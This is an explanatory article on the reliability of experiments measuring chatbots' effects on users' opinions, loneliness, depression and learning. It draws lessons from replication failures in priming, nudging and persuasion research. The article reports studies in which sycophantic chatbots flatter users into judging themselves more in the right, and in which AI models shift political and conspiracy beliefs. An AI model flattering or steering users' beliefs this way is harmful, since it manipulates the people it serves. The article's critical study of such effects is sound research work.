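# How reliable are experiments on AI's psychological effects on users?

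## What do these experiments measure, and how are they run?

In experiments on the psychological effects of AI, researchers have people talk to a chatbot and then measure whether something about those people has changed, such as an opinion or how lonely they feel. ChatGPT is the best known of these chatbots, which run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to produce fluent replies. Researchers have run hundreds of these experiments, mostly online and with paid volunteers, and lawmakers and AI companies have begun to cite the results.

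Most people learn of the results through headlines, which rarely explain how they were obtained. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* describes an experiment at the University of Washington. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the odds of at least moderate depression "jumped 30 per cent among daily users" of AI, but that figure comes from a survey, in which researchers asked people how often they used a chatbot rather than giving them one. The two kinds of study support very different conclusions.

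### Five families of outcome

The claims fall into five groups. Researchers who study beliefs ask people how much they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a chat with an AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues.

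To study how people judge their own conduct, researchers usually ask them how far they were in the right in a quarrel and how willing they are to make amends. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot, which tended to agree with, flatter or validate the user, or a non-sycophantic one. Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points further towards "in the right" than those who had talked to the other. The scale ran from 1 to 7, according to an earlier preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025).

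Researchers measure loneliness and dependence with questionnaires that participants fill in several times over some weeks. The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 items, such as "I am no longer close to anyone", which people score from 0 to 3. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants completed it four times in 21 days while they either used Replika, a companion chatbot, or played word games each day. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks and also measured emotional dependence on the chatbot, which includes distress at separation from it.

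Researchers measure mental-health symptoms with standard clinical questionnaires. The PHQ-9 lists nine symptoms of depression, and people score each from 0 to 3 for how often they had it in the past two weeks. Totals run from 0 to 27, and 10 or more counts as at least moderate depression. The GAD-7 scores seven anxiety symptoms the same way, for a total of up to 21. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) gave both questionnaires to 147 adults before and after three weeks of using a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT, or neither.

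Thinking and learning is the only one of the five families where answers are right or wrong, since the other four rely almost entirely on what people report about themselves. In these experiments, people practise with an AI and then take a test without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a school trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which roughly 1,000 students practised maths with or without GPT-4. The AI group did 48% better in practice than the group without it, but 17% worse on the unaided exam. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with fraction problems in a session of about 13 minutes.

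### One session, step by step

A short experiment takes about 15 minutes. In one, *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues recruited 266 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid them $3 each. Participants first answered questions about themselves and their view of AI. The researchers then showed each of them one of 50 disputed topics, such as whether apps may sell precise location data. Participants gave a first rating of how far they agreed and how sure they were, and explained why.

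The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first debated the topic with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model they had instructed to take the opposite side. The second debated a version whose instructions also included the person's own earlier answers. People in both groups had to chat for at least ten minutes and send at least five messages. The third group, for comparison, read a fixed statement of the opposing view, could search the web, and spent the same amount of time reflecting and writing a note. Everyone then answered the opinion questions again. Jiang and colleagues report no later follow-up.

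People who debated the standard chatbot shifted by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale, but the comparison group shifted by 0.75 points without a chatbot. Compared with that group, the standard chatbot added about 0.12 points and the personalised version about 0.18, neither clearly different from zero. Jiang and colleagues also measured only the size of each shift, not its direction, so these averages don't distinguish people who became more committed to their original view from people who moved away from it.

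The researcher's choices at each step can alter the result. In the original set-up for studying conspiracy beliefs, people explained their evidence and then gave their first rating of an AI-written restatement of their account. *Just the Facts* (2026) raises two problems with this. Explaining a belief may itself weaken it, which changes the baseline. The restatement also often includes the person's evidence, so a lower second rating may mean only that they have given up one argument while still believing the conspiracy. The researchers therefore ran a version in which people gave the first rating before explaining their evidence.

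Experiments also differ in whether and when they follow up with participants. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a GPT-4o chat remained after a month. Longer experiments repeat both the chats and the measurements. Fang and colleagues told participants in their four-week trial to chat for at least five minutes a day, though those using text averaged only 4.35 minutes. Participants received $100 for completing the study, according to its companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

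### The arithmetic, with ten invented people

Suppose ten people rate the statement "The voting age should be 16" from 0 to 100. Researchers have randomly assigned five of them to a chatbot that argues for the statement, and five to a comparison group that chats about something else.

| Group | Ratings at the end | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 25, 55, 60, 65, 95 | 60 |
| Comparison | 30, 30, 55, 80, 80 | 55 |

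The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' averages, 5 points. Whether that is large depends on how much scores vary within each group. The standard deviation, the usual measure of that variation, is 25 points in both groups. Dividing the effect by it gives the standardised effect size, d = 5/25 = 0.2. Because d has no units, researchers can use it to compare an effect on an opinion scale with an effect on a depression score.

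A percentage point is the unit for a difference between two percentages. Four of the five chatbot users (80%) ended above 50, compared with three of the five others (60%). The gap is 20 percentage points, though a journalist could also call it a rise of a third. Persuasion researchers also use percentage points for steps on a 0–100 scale. Hackenburg and colleagues report an average effect of 9.4 percentage points, which means that ratings moved by an average of 9.4 steps. It does not mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides.

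With ten people, chance could easily produce a gap of 5 points. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Here the interval runs from −31 to +41 points, which is too wide to be useful. With 500 people in each group and the same averages and spread, it would run from about 2 to 8. When the interval leaves out zero, researchers call the result statistically significant. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, which pools multiple trials, reports a significant effect for depression (d = −0.40, interval from −0.62 to −0.17) but not for anxiety (d = −0.03, interval from −0.15 to 0.09).

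Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. The minimum detectable effect turns this round: it is the smallest true effect that the study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. For two equal groups of n people, a good approximation is

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard deviation × √(2/n)

The smallest difference a study can reliably detect is about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant, and the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for 80% of studies to find a significant result. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a study with 50 people per group can detect a difference of 14 points, and one with 500 per group can detect about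 4.4. Halving the smallest detectable difference takes four times as many people.

The formula can be used to check real studies. Jiang and colleagues had about 83 people per group after exclusions (they report a total of 259, but their groups add up to 249), which is enough to detect a d of roughly 0.43. They had planned for an effect size of 0.2 with 90% power and calculated that they needed 264 people in all. If that 0.2 is a d, they needed about 525 people per group, and with 83 a true effect of that size would reach significance only about one time in four. If it is Cohen's f, equivalent to a d of 0.4, then 264 is the right total, but only for two groups. The study therefore doesn't show that chatbots have no effect on opinions. The interval around its estimate of 0.12 points runs from about −0.22 to 0.46, which is consistent with no effect or with a shift of nearly half a point.

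Small studies that do find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, because an estimate from a small sample has to be large to reach significance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Kuta and colleagues, for example, calculated their sample size to detect only a very large effect, a d of 1.24.

### Why random assignment supports a causal claim

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,500 people to three groups. Before the treatment, the groups' average attitudes were 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3 on a 0–100 scale, and their ages and political leanings also matched closely. Random assignment tends to balance unmeasured differences too, such as stubbornness or mood. If the groups differ after the treatment by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the obvious cause, because it is the only systematic difference between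 them.

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey of 20,847 people behind the Malay Mail story. Its groups had no such balance, because respondents had chosen for themselves how often to use AI. Of the daily AI users, 32% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, against 26% of the rest. Daily users were also more likely to be men (61.5% against 48.5%) and to have household incomes of at least $100,000 (34% against 18%). The researchers adjusted for such differences and still found that daily users scored about one point higher on the 27-point scale. They could not adjust for what they had not recorded, such as earlier psychiatric diagnoses. They also could not tell whether AI use or depression came first, and they wrote that the data fit depression leading to AI use equally well.

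The same team then used survey data to approximate an experiment. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) weighted the data to make people who used AI several times a week comparable with people who used it less, then compared the two groups' depression scores in a later survey. The difference was −0.18 points, with an interval from −0.94 to 0.59. In a passage that appears in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, they suggest that the earlier kind of finding "may have arisen from confounding", meaning that some third factor drove both AI use and depression. This is better evidence than the first survey, but weighting can balance only what the survey recorded, and just 16.3% of the original respondents answered the later survey.

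Even in an experiment, random assignment supports causal conclusions only about what the researchers randomised. Fang and colleagues randomised whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT and what they talked about. Everyone had a chatbot, and people chose how long to use it. The finding that heavier users ended up lonelier is therefore a correlation, open to the same doubts as the survey. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of four models, with no group that did not chat. That design can show whether the models' effects differ, but not how opinions would have changed without them.

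### Preregistration, publication bias, attrition and external validity

Preregistration is a public, dated record of a study's hypotheses and planned analysis, made before the researchers see the data. It stops them from presenting a chance finding as a prediction. Kuta and colleagues preregistered the prediction that their therapy chatbot would beat both no treatment and ChatGPT. On the PHQ-9 it beat no treatment (d = −0.47), but it did not beat ChatGPT on any scale. ChatGPT also beat no treatment (d = −0.44), but they labelled that comparison exploratory because they had not preregistered a prediction about it.

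Publication bias arises when journals and authors publish striking results more often than dull ones. A pooled analysis has the same bias because it can include only the trials its authors can find.

Attrition is the loss of participants before a study ends, and it biases results most when the groups lose different kinds of people. Exclusions by the researchers can do the same. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. People with an AI could meet this requirement by asking it for the answers, so 185 of 191 stayed in. Only 120 of 163 stayed in without AI, and those excluded were the weakest. The AI group then did worse on a test without AI (d = −0.45). In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on an easy test taken before anyone had an AI. The groups lost similar shares, and the gap was smaller (d =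 −0.20), with the AI group solving 71% of problems against 77%. The researchers had also changed the screen layout, and chance may explain part of the difference between the experiments, but the first one probably overstated the gap.

External validity is how well a result carries over to other people, settings, times and AI models. Carrillo and colleagues invited 2,545 Italian adults, of whom 814 finished all four weekly chats, and people that patient may not be typical. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would keep up demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey, although their participants averaged seven turns when only two were required for payment.

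### From a rating on a screen to a claim about society

Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is "a societal risk to people's self-perceptions and interpersonal relationships". In their live-chat experiment, people picked a number about one point higher on a seven-point scale, and it takes a series of assumptions to get from that result to the conclusion.

The number has to reflect what participants think, not what they guess the researcher hopes to see from cues in the study (demand characteristics). The difference between the groups has to come from the chat, which random assignment ensures unless dropouts make the groups no longer comparable. The difference also has to be more than a chance result that was published because it was striking. With 800 people and an interval from 0.81 to 1.26, this result appears to meet that condition. Finally, the comparison has to suit the claim.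 Everyone in this experiment talked to a chatbot, so the result cannot show how they would have judged themselves after talking to a friend or to nobody.

To affect people's relationships, the change that Cheng and colleagues measured has to last beyond the session, but they collected their ratings immediately after the chat. It also has to change behaviour, and they measured willingness to apologise rather than actual apologies. People have to choose to have such conversations outside the study, with chatbots that flatter about as much as this one did. The researchers checked that their chatbot endorsed users' actions at rates similar to those of commercial models. Finally, the effect has to be large enough, in enough people, to make a difference to relationships that many other things already influence, including friends who take a person's side.

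## What did failed replications in priming, nudging and persuasion research show?

Long before chatbots, psychologists and economists claimed that a brief, inexpensive experience could change what people do or believe. When other researchers repeated many of the experiments behind those claims, many effects disappeared or shrank to a fraction of their published size, though some were replicated. The reasons differ by field and are more useful for judging the chatbot studies than the overall failure rate.

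### Priming: the stopwatch and the experimenter

In priming experiments, psychologists expose people to a word or an image and test whether it changes their later behaviour without their noticing. John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows ran the most famous one in 1996. They had students unscramble sentences, which for half the group included words linked to old age, such as "wrinkle". An accomplice with a stopwatch then timed each student walking 9.75 metres down a corridor. The students who saw the old-age words took about 8.3 seconds and the others about 7.3. A second run with 30 more students gave almost the same result.

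That is a very large effect (a d of about 1.0), and about the smallest that groups of 15 can reliably detect. Either a few words really do slow people down that much, or something else contributed to the result.

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, noticed two weak points in the design. A person timing with a stopwatch makes errors, and those errors can lean towards what the person expects. Also, the accomplice in the corridor did not know which students had seen the old-age words, but Bargh and colleagues reported no such precaution for the experimenter who handed out the task. Doyen and colleagues repeated the study with 120 students in Brussels, timed them with infrared sensors hidden in the corridor, and put the tasks in sealed envelopes. Students who had seen the old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others 6.39. A rough interval around that difference runs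 from 0.7 seconds faster to 0.5 seconds slower, which excludes a slowdown of a full second.

The researchers then tried to produce the effect in a second experiment with 50 students. They recruited ten experimenters and told half of them that the old-age words would make people walk more slowly, and the other half the opposite. To make this convincing, they instructed each experimenter's first "participant" to walk as predicted. They also told the experimenters that the sensors were unreliable and asked them to use a stopwatch as well.

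| What experimenters expected | Timing method | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Infrared | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Infrared | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

Stopwatch timings alone would have suggested that old-age words slow people down or speed them up, depending on what the experimenter expected. The sensors show that the speeding up was a timing error. The slowing down was real, but it appeared only when experimenters expected it, presumably because they treated those students differently. Doyen and colleagues conclude that the words matter only when the experimenter's behaviour is consistent with them. This finding is less secure than their first result and needs repeating, because it rests on only about a dozen people in each cell of the table and five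 experimenters per expectation.

Other priming claims also failed to replicate. *Priming Intelligent Behavior* describes a report by Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg that people answer more general-knowledge questions correctly after thinking about professors than about football hooligans. The original gap was about 13 percentage points. O'Donnell and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 23 laboratories with 4,493 people and found an average gap of 0.14 percentage points.

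Psychologists have repeatedly found a simpler kind of priming, in which people recognise the word "nurse" faster just after reading "doctor". The measured response follows the cue immediately and lasts a fraction of a second. Findings that priming also changes complicated behaviour minutes later did not replicate.

### How many findings hold up?

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, published repeats of 100 psychology studies. Although 97% of the original studies had reported a significant result, only 36% of the repeats did, and the average effect was about half its original size. A repeat can miss a real effect by chance, or differ from the original in some way that matters, as Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2016. The 36% is therefore not the share of psychology that is true, though people often read it that way.

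A much larger project, SCORE, has since covered more fields. It involved 865 researchers and was funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Its replication paper, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covers 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications produced a significant result in the original direction for 49% of the papers and in the opposite direction for another 10%. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications (equivalent to d of about 0.5 and 0.2).

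News coverage such as Dolan (2026), *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, reported that about half of findings replicated, but that figure depends heavily on what counts as success. The SCORE team applied 13 criteria and got success rates from 29% to 75%. Their replications were large enough to detect effects of the originally reported size almost every time (median power 99.6%), but they could miss real effects if the original sizes were exaggerated. A study with 99.6% power to detect a correlation of 0.25 has only about 44% power to detect one of 0.10. Some of the failures are therefore probably real effects that are much smaller than first reported. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalysed the SCORE data and concluded that one original study and one replication are often not enough to settle the matter. With methods that correct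 for bias in the original, the combined evidence still pointed to some effect in 59% to 81% of pairs, but its size was much closer to the replication's estimate than to the original's.

For a chatbot study, then, "will it replicate?" is often too crude a question. The direction may survive while most of the size disappears.

### The arithmetic of exaggeration

This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose talking to a chatbot has a real but small effect on some attitude (d = 0.10), and many teams each test it with 50 people per group.

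The standard error of each team's estimate is √(2/50) = 0.20, so an estimate is statistically significant only if it is above 0.39 or below −0.39. Because the true effect is 0.10, a team finds a significant positive effect only if chance adds 0.29 or more to its estimate, which happens about 7% of the time. Another 0.7% of teams find a significant effect in the wrong direction, so the power is about 8%.

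Out of 1,000 such teams, about 72 get a significant result in the right direction, and their estimates average 0.48, nearly five times the true effect. Seven get a significant result with the wrong sign. The other 921 get no significant result, although the effect is real. If journals print mainly the significant results, readers see studies that consistently report a medium-sized effect, even if every paper is honest.

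Larger studies shrink the problem quickly:

| People per group | Smallest significant d | Power if the true d is 0.10 | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 8% | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 35% | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | 0.06 | 89% | 0.11 |

(The last column counts only estimates in the right direction.)

The therapy-chatbot trial by Kuta and colleagues had about 49 people per group, which is close to the first row. For depression, the advantages they reported over no treatment are barely above the smallest differences that would be statistically significant in a trial of that size. Those estimates may be right, but the true effects could easily be half as large.

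### Nudging: what happens to a whole literature

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or changing its cost by much. Examples include reminder letters, simpler forms and pension schemes that enrol people unless they opt out. Governments liked the idea, and more than 200 public "nudge units" now exist worldwide.

In early 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and reported an average effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.43. They found signs of publication bias and calculated that the true average could be as low as 0.08 if the bias was severe, but they still gave 0.43 in their conclusion.

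Three groups of critics replied within months. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined two kinds of correction. One estimates how much less likely researchers are to publish a non-significant result and adjusts for the missing results. The other plots effects against their precision to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, since bias inflates small studies most. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. Bakdash and Marusich, in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, showed that the distribution of published effects looks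 cut off on its low side, as if weak and negative results had been removed.

The title of Maier and colleagues' paper can suggest a stronger conclusion than their data support. After correction, the data were about as likely if the average nudge has no effect as if it has one. They found good evidence that nudges that only give information have no average effect, but they could not settle the question for nudges that change the structure of a choice. Effects also varied enormously, so an average of 0.04 could reflect many useless nudges and a few strong ones. Szaszi and colleagues single out defaults, such as automatic enrolment, as an exception to their pessimism. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues more broadly that critics who replaced one average with another were still giving a single number for nudges that have no common effect.

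Small studies might report larger effects because their authors didn't report failures, or because a small study can use a more intensive treatment. Bias correction can mistake the effect of a more intensive treatment for unreported failures. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, faced this problem when they analysed 144 estimates of attempts to make people save energy, recycle and so on without paying them. Before correction, the average effect was 0.34 in studies with fewer than 100 people per group, 0.14 in those with 100 to 500, and 0.03 in the largest. Their full correction gave an average of zero. When they dropped the part of the method that relies on differences between small and large studies, the evidence favoured neither zero nor a real effect.

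*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) had the widest scope, covering 6,327 randomised trials of incentives, nudges and similar measures. The average reported effect was 0.17. After correction it was small but above zero, at 0.06 with an interval from 0.04 to 0.08.

### From academic journals to government letters

Statistical corrections always rely on guesses about unseen studies. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided this by obtaining data from every trial that two American nudge units had run. It compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. The outcomes were yes-or-no actions, such as getting vaccinated or re-enrolling in a savings plan. On average, nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

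Most of the difference seems to come from selective publication rather than from leaving the laboratory. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academics were only a tenth as likely to write up and publish a trial with no significant result as one with at least one significant result. Correcting for that lowers the academic average to 3.9 points, which removes about two-thirds of the gap, though their preferred figure is about 70%.

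Statistical power has no separate slice of the gap, because it does its damage only in company with publication bias. The typical academic nudge had 484 people in its group and could reliably detect an effect of 6.3 points; the typical government one had 10,006 and could detect 0.8. DellaVigna and Linos simulated what the published average would be under each combination:

| | Academic nudges | Government nudges |
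|---|---|---|
| Small samples, publication bias | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| Large samples, publication bias | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Small samples, no publication bias | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Large samples, no publication bias | 3.8 | 1.4 |

(Figures are percentage points. The simulated 7.3 stands for the observed 8.7, which the model does not match exactly.)

In the bottom two rows, sample size does not change the average. Small studies are noisy, but their errors cancel out if all results are reported. In the right-hand column, publication bias and small samples together inflate the estimate to more than double the true effect of 1.4.

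The remaining gap, 3.8 points against 1.4, reflects differences in the nudges and their setting. Academics more often approached people in person or redesigned the choice itself, while government teams mostly sent letters and emails. These differences in content account for about a fifth of the original gap. Having academics on the team does not seem to matter. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) found an average effect of 1.0 points in government trials with direct academic involvement, no higher than in the rest.

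These shares are very imprecise. The two-thirds estimate has a standard error of 26 percentage points, and the corrected academic average is not significantly different from the government one. The two groups also tested different nudges, so nobody has shown how the effect of a particular nudge changes when a government uses it instead of academic researchers. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022), a post on the blog Data Colada, argues that the results behind the 8.7 average are too different from one another to be averaged at all.

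Even the government figure may be slightly high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, point out that a complete set of trials can still be missing some results from each trial. Their models gave suggestive but not conclusive evidence that negative results were missing. They also compared 32 analysis plans from one of the units with its final reports and found that 28 plans gave no sample size, which leaves researchers free to stop collecting data when the results look favourable.

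Still, a gain of 1.4 percentage points on a base of 17.3% is worthwhile when it requires only redrafting a letter. The practitioners who ran these trials had roughly accurate expectations, with a median forecast of 1.95 points, while the median academic forecast 4.0. Researchers who had learned from the journals had picked up their bias, so they would presumably plan their next studies with too few participants.

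### Persuasion: a fraud, a real effect and many small ones

In December 2014, *Science* published a paper by Michael LaCour and Donald Green reporting that a doorstep conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser raised support for same-sex marriage, and that the change was still there nine months later. Two other political scientists, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, admired the study and planned a similar one, but far fewer people answered their surveys. With Peter Aronow, they examined the 2014 paper's data. The opening ratings matched those in an existing national survey, later ratings looked like the earlier ones with random noise added, and the survey firm that had supposedly done the work had no knowledge of it. Green asked for a retraction. LaCour denied making up the data but could not produce the original responses, and *Science* retracted the paper in May 2015.

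The study's reported random assignment and large sample don't make its result reliable, because neither existed. This came to light when researchers tried to repeat the study and then got access to its data.

Broockman and Kalla then actually ran the experiment. In a Miami trial with 501 voters, 56 canvassers held conversations of about ten minutes about either transgender people or, for comparison, recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Broockman and Kalla reported in 2016 that this reduced prejudice for at least three months. Canvassers who were not transgender also succeeded, which contradicts LaCour's claim that lasting change depended on the canvasser's identity. In 2020 they published three more experiments, with 6,869 voters in seven places, and again found changes that lasted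 for months, so LaCour's claim was partly right even though his evidence was fraudulent.

Those conversations are not typical of political persuasion. Kalla and Broockman (2018) also pooled 49 field experiments on ordinary campaign contact, such as visits, calls and mail, in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact long before the election did have an effect when researchers measured opinions straight away, but it faded before polling day. Campaigns did better in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party.

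Political television advertisements persuade people slightly. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments in which about 34,000 people saw either political advertisements or one for car insurance. The political advertisements moved people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and their intended vote by about 0.7 percentage points. Across the 49 political advertisements tested, the effects varied little with who was speaking, who was watching, or when. This is evidence against a common defence of weak average results, which is that the message works on the right people at the right moment.

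These results matter for interpreting a report that a chatbot moved opinions by nine points on a 100-point scale. Given these results, a claim that an effect is large, general and lasting all at once is unusual and needs strong evidence. They don't show that the chatbot result is wrong, since a long, responsive conversation has more in common with Broockman and Kalla's canvassing than with a 30-second advertisement.

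### Questions to put to a chatbot study

Each of these would have caught a problem in one of the cases above.

- How far is the estimate from the smallest one that a study of this size could call significant? If it is only just above, expect it to shrink.
- Would anyone have heard about the study if it had found nothing?
- Could the people or instruments doing the measuring have leaned towards the expected answer?
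- Has another team repeated it with new participants, and how large was the effect then?
- Did the researchers measure what people did, or only a rating, and how long afterwards?
- Can outsiders get the original data, including the chats?

The comparison with the older fields is unfair to chatbot research in some respects. As far as DellaVigna and Linos could tell, none of the academic nudge trials in their sample was preregistered, whereas many chatbot studies are. Several chatbot studies are also very large. Hackenburg and colleagues had so many participants that the winner's curse nearly disappears from their main results, and their average effect can't be a fluke that was selected for publication. The treatment is stronger too. Ten minutes of argument changing an opinion is far less surprising than the word "wrinkle" changing someone's walk. And online experiments have no experimenter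 in the room whose expectations could influence participants, which was the problem Doyen and colleagues found, although participants can still work out what a study is about.

Large samples and preregistration solve only some of these problems. If people move their rating by two points because they think they ought to, researchers with a sample of 50,000 will measure that shift very precisely and report it as an effect of the chatbot. The nudge trials had faults, but they counted vaccinations and savings accounts, while most chatbot experiments still rely on ratings that people give on a slider.

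Modern research practices also don't guarantee that outsiders can check the work. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to recalculate the results of 64 articles published in a leading psychology journal in 2024 and 2025. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles when they started from the final data, and 28% when they started from the raw data, before any cleaning or exclusion of participants.

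## Do the findings that chatbots change political and conspiracy beliefs hold up?

In all of the best-known experiments, people who talked to a chatbot arguing for a position moved towards that position on average. The size of the effect varies widely between experiments, and the leading explanation for it failed when a second team tested it. Some of the changes last for weeks, but one often-cited figure for how much of the change remains comes from a method that can indicate persistence where there is none.

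### Conspiracy theories

This work began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory and asked each to describe the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then either argued against the theory for three rounds of messages or, for comparison, chatted about something unrelated. Among those it argued with, belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, which is equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect had not shrunk two months later.

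The comparison group rules out some explanations, such as a general effect of chatting with an AI or of answering the same question twice. It does not rule out that people became less sure because they spent ten minutes thinking critically about their belief. Meyer and colleagues have since found that reflection without a chatbot also weakened belief. The original team credits the facts and evidence that the AI supplied, in *Just the Facts*. Both could contribute. To measure each one's share, a trial would need a group that reflects for as long as the others chat.

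Researchers have also reported drops in belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and in theories about fast-moving events, where a model has less settled evidence to draw on. This is good evidence that the method works on new topics, but members of the original team did much of the research, so it is weaker evidence that other researchers would get the same result.

*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) is presented as a replication, but it can't fill that gap. Dollman got his data from Costello, who with his colleagues had set up debunkbot.com, a public website where anyone could argue with their chatbot. Of the visitors who finished and shared their answers, 61% ended less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% ended more certain. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have lowered their rating anyway. People who give a very high rating the first time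 tend to give a lower one the second time, whatever happens in between.

The visitors were also an odd sample for the purpose. About 68% leaned towards the Democrats, and more had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. According to an automatic check, 44% of those who wrote a description had not described a conspiracy theory, but most of them continued anyway. The rating slider started at 50, so anyone who clicked through without touching it was recorded as uncertain both before and after. Dollman acknowledges most of these problems and calls the analysis exploratory.

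Wardle, Brown and Scales object that before-and-after ratings miss resistance that is visible in the transcripts, a problem that applies even to the randomised studies. In Dollman's data, for example, many visitors' messages were very short, and some said only that they did not believe the chatbot or were not convinced. If such a person then moves the slider from 90 to 75, the researchers count them as partly persuaded. The person may have been persuaded but unwilling to admit it to a machine, or may just have been polite to the researchers. Researchers can't tell which from the rating alone, and most of the published results rely only on ratings.

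### Elections and policies

The largest political study, a British one by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared people whom an AI had tried to persuade with people who had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 points among participants who disagreed with the AI's position at the start. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training they had tested would produce an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among those who disagreed.

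In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. They later ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections, and with 501 people in Massachusetts on whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in the *Nature* commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the American effect at 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale of candidate preference. In Massachusetts, the effect reached double digits.

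The third study is *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Chen, Kalla and Le (2026). Joshua Kalla had earlier run the canvassing experiments with David Broockman. In August 2025, the team assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues, cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants or a $15 minimum wage. Some chatted with one of four AI models that argued for the tuition policy or against the higher wage, while others watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page. Another group assigned to the tuition issue watched a real campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds. In November, the team ran a second experiment with 6,157 people and mostly newer models, in which the chatbot always argued against the person's existing view.

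| Topic | People | Compared with | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 2,190 | AI chat about something else | Belief down by about 20% |
| 707 British issues | 76,977 | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale |
| US presidential election | 2,306 | AI supporting the other candidate | 2–3 percentage points in stated vote |
| Canadian election | 1,530 | AI supporting the other candidate | 8–10 percentage points in stated vote |
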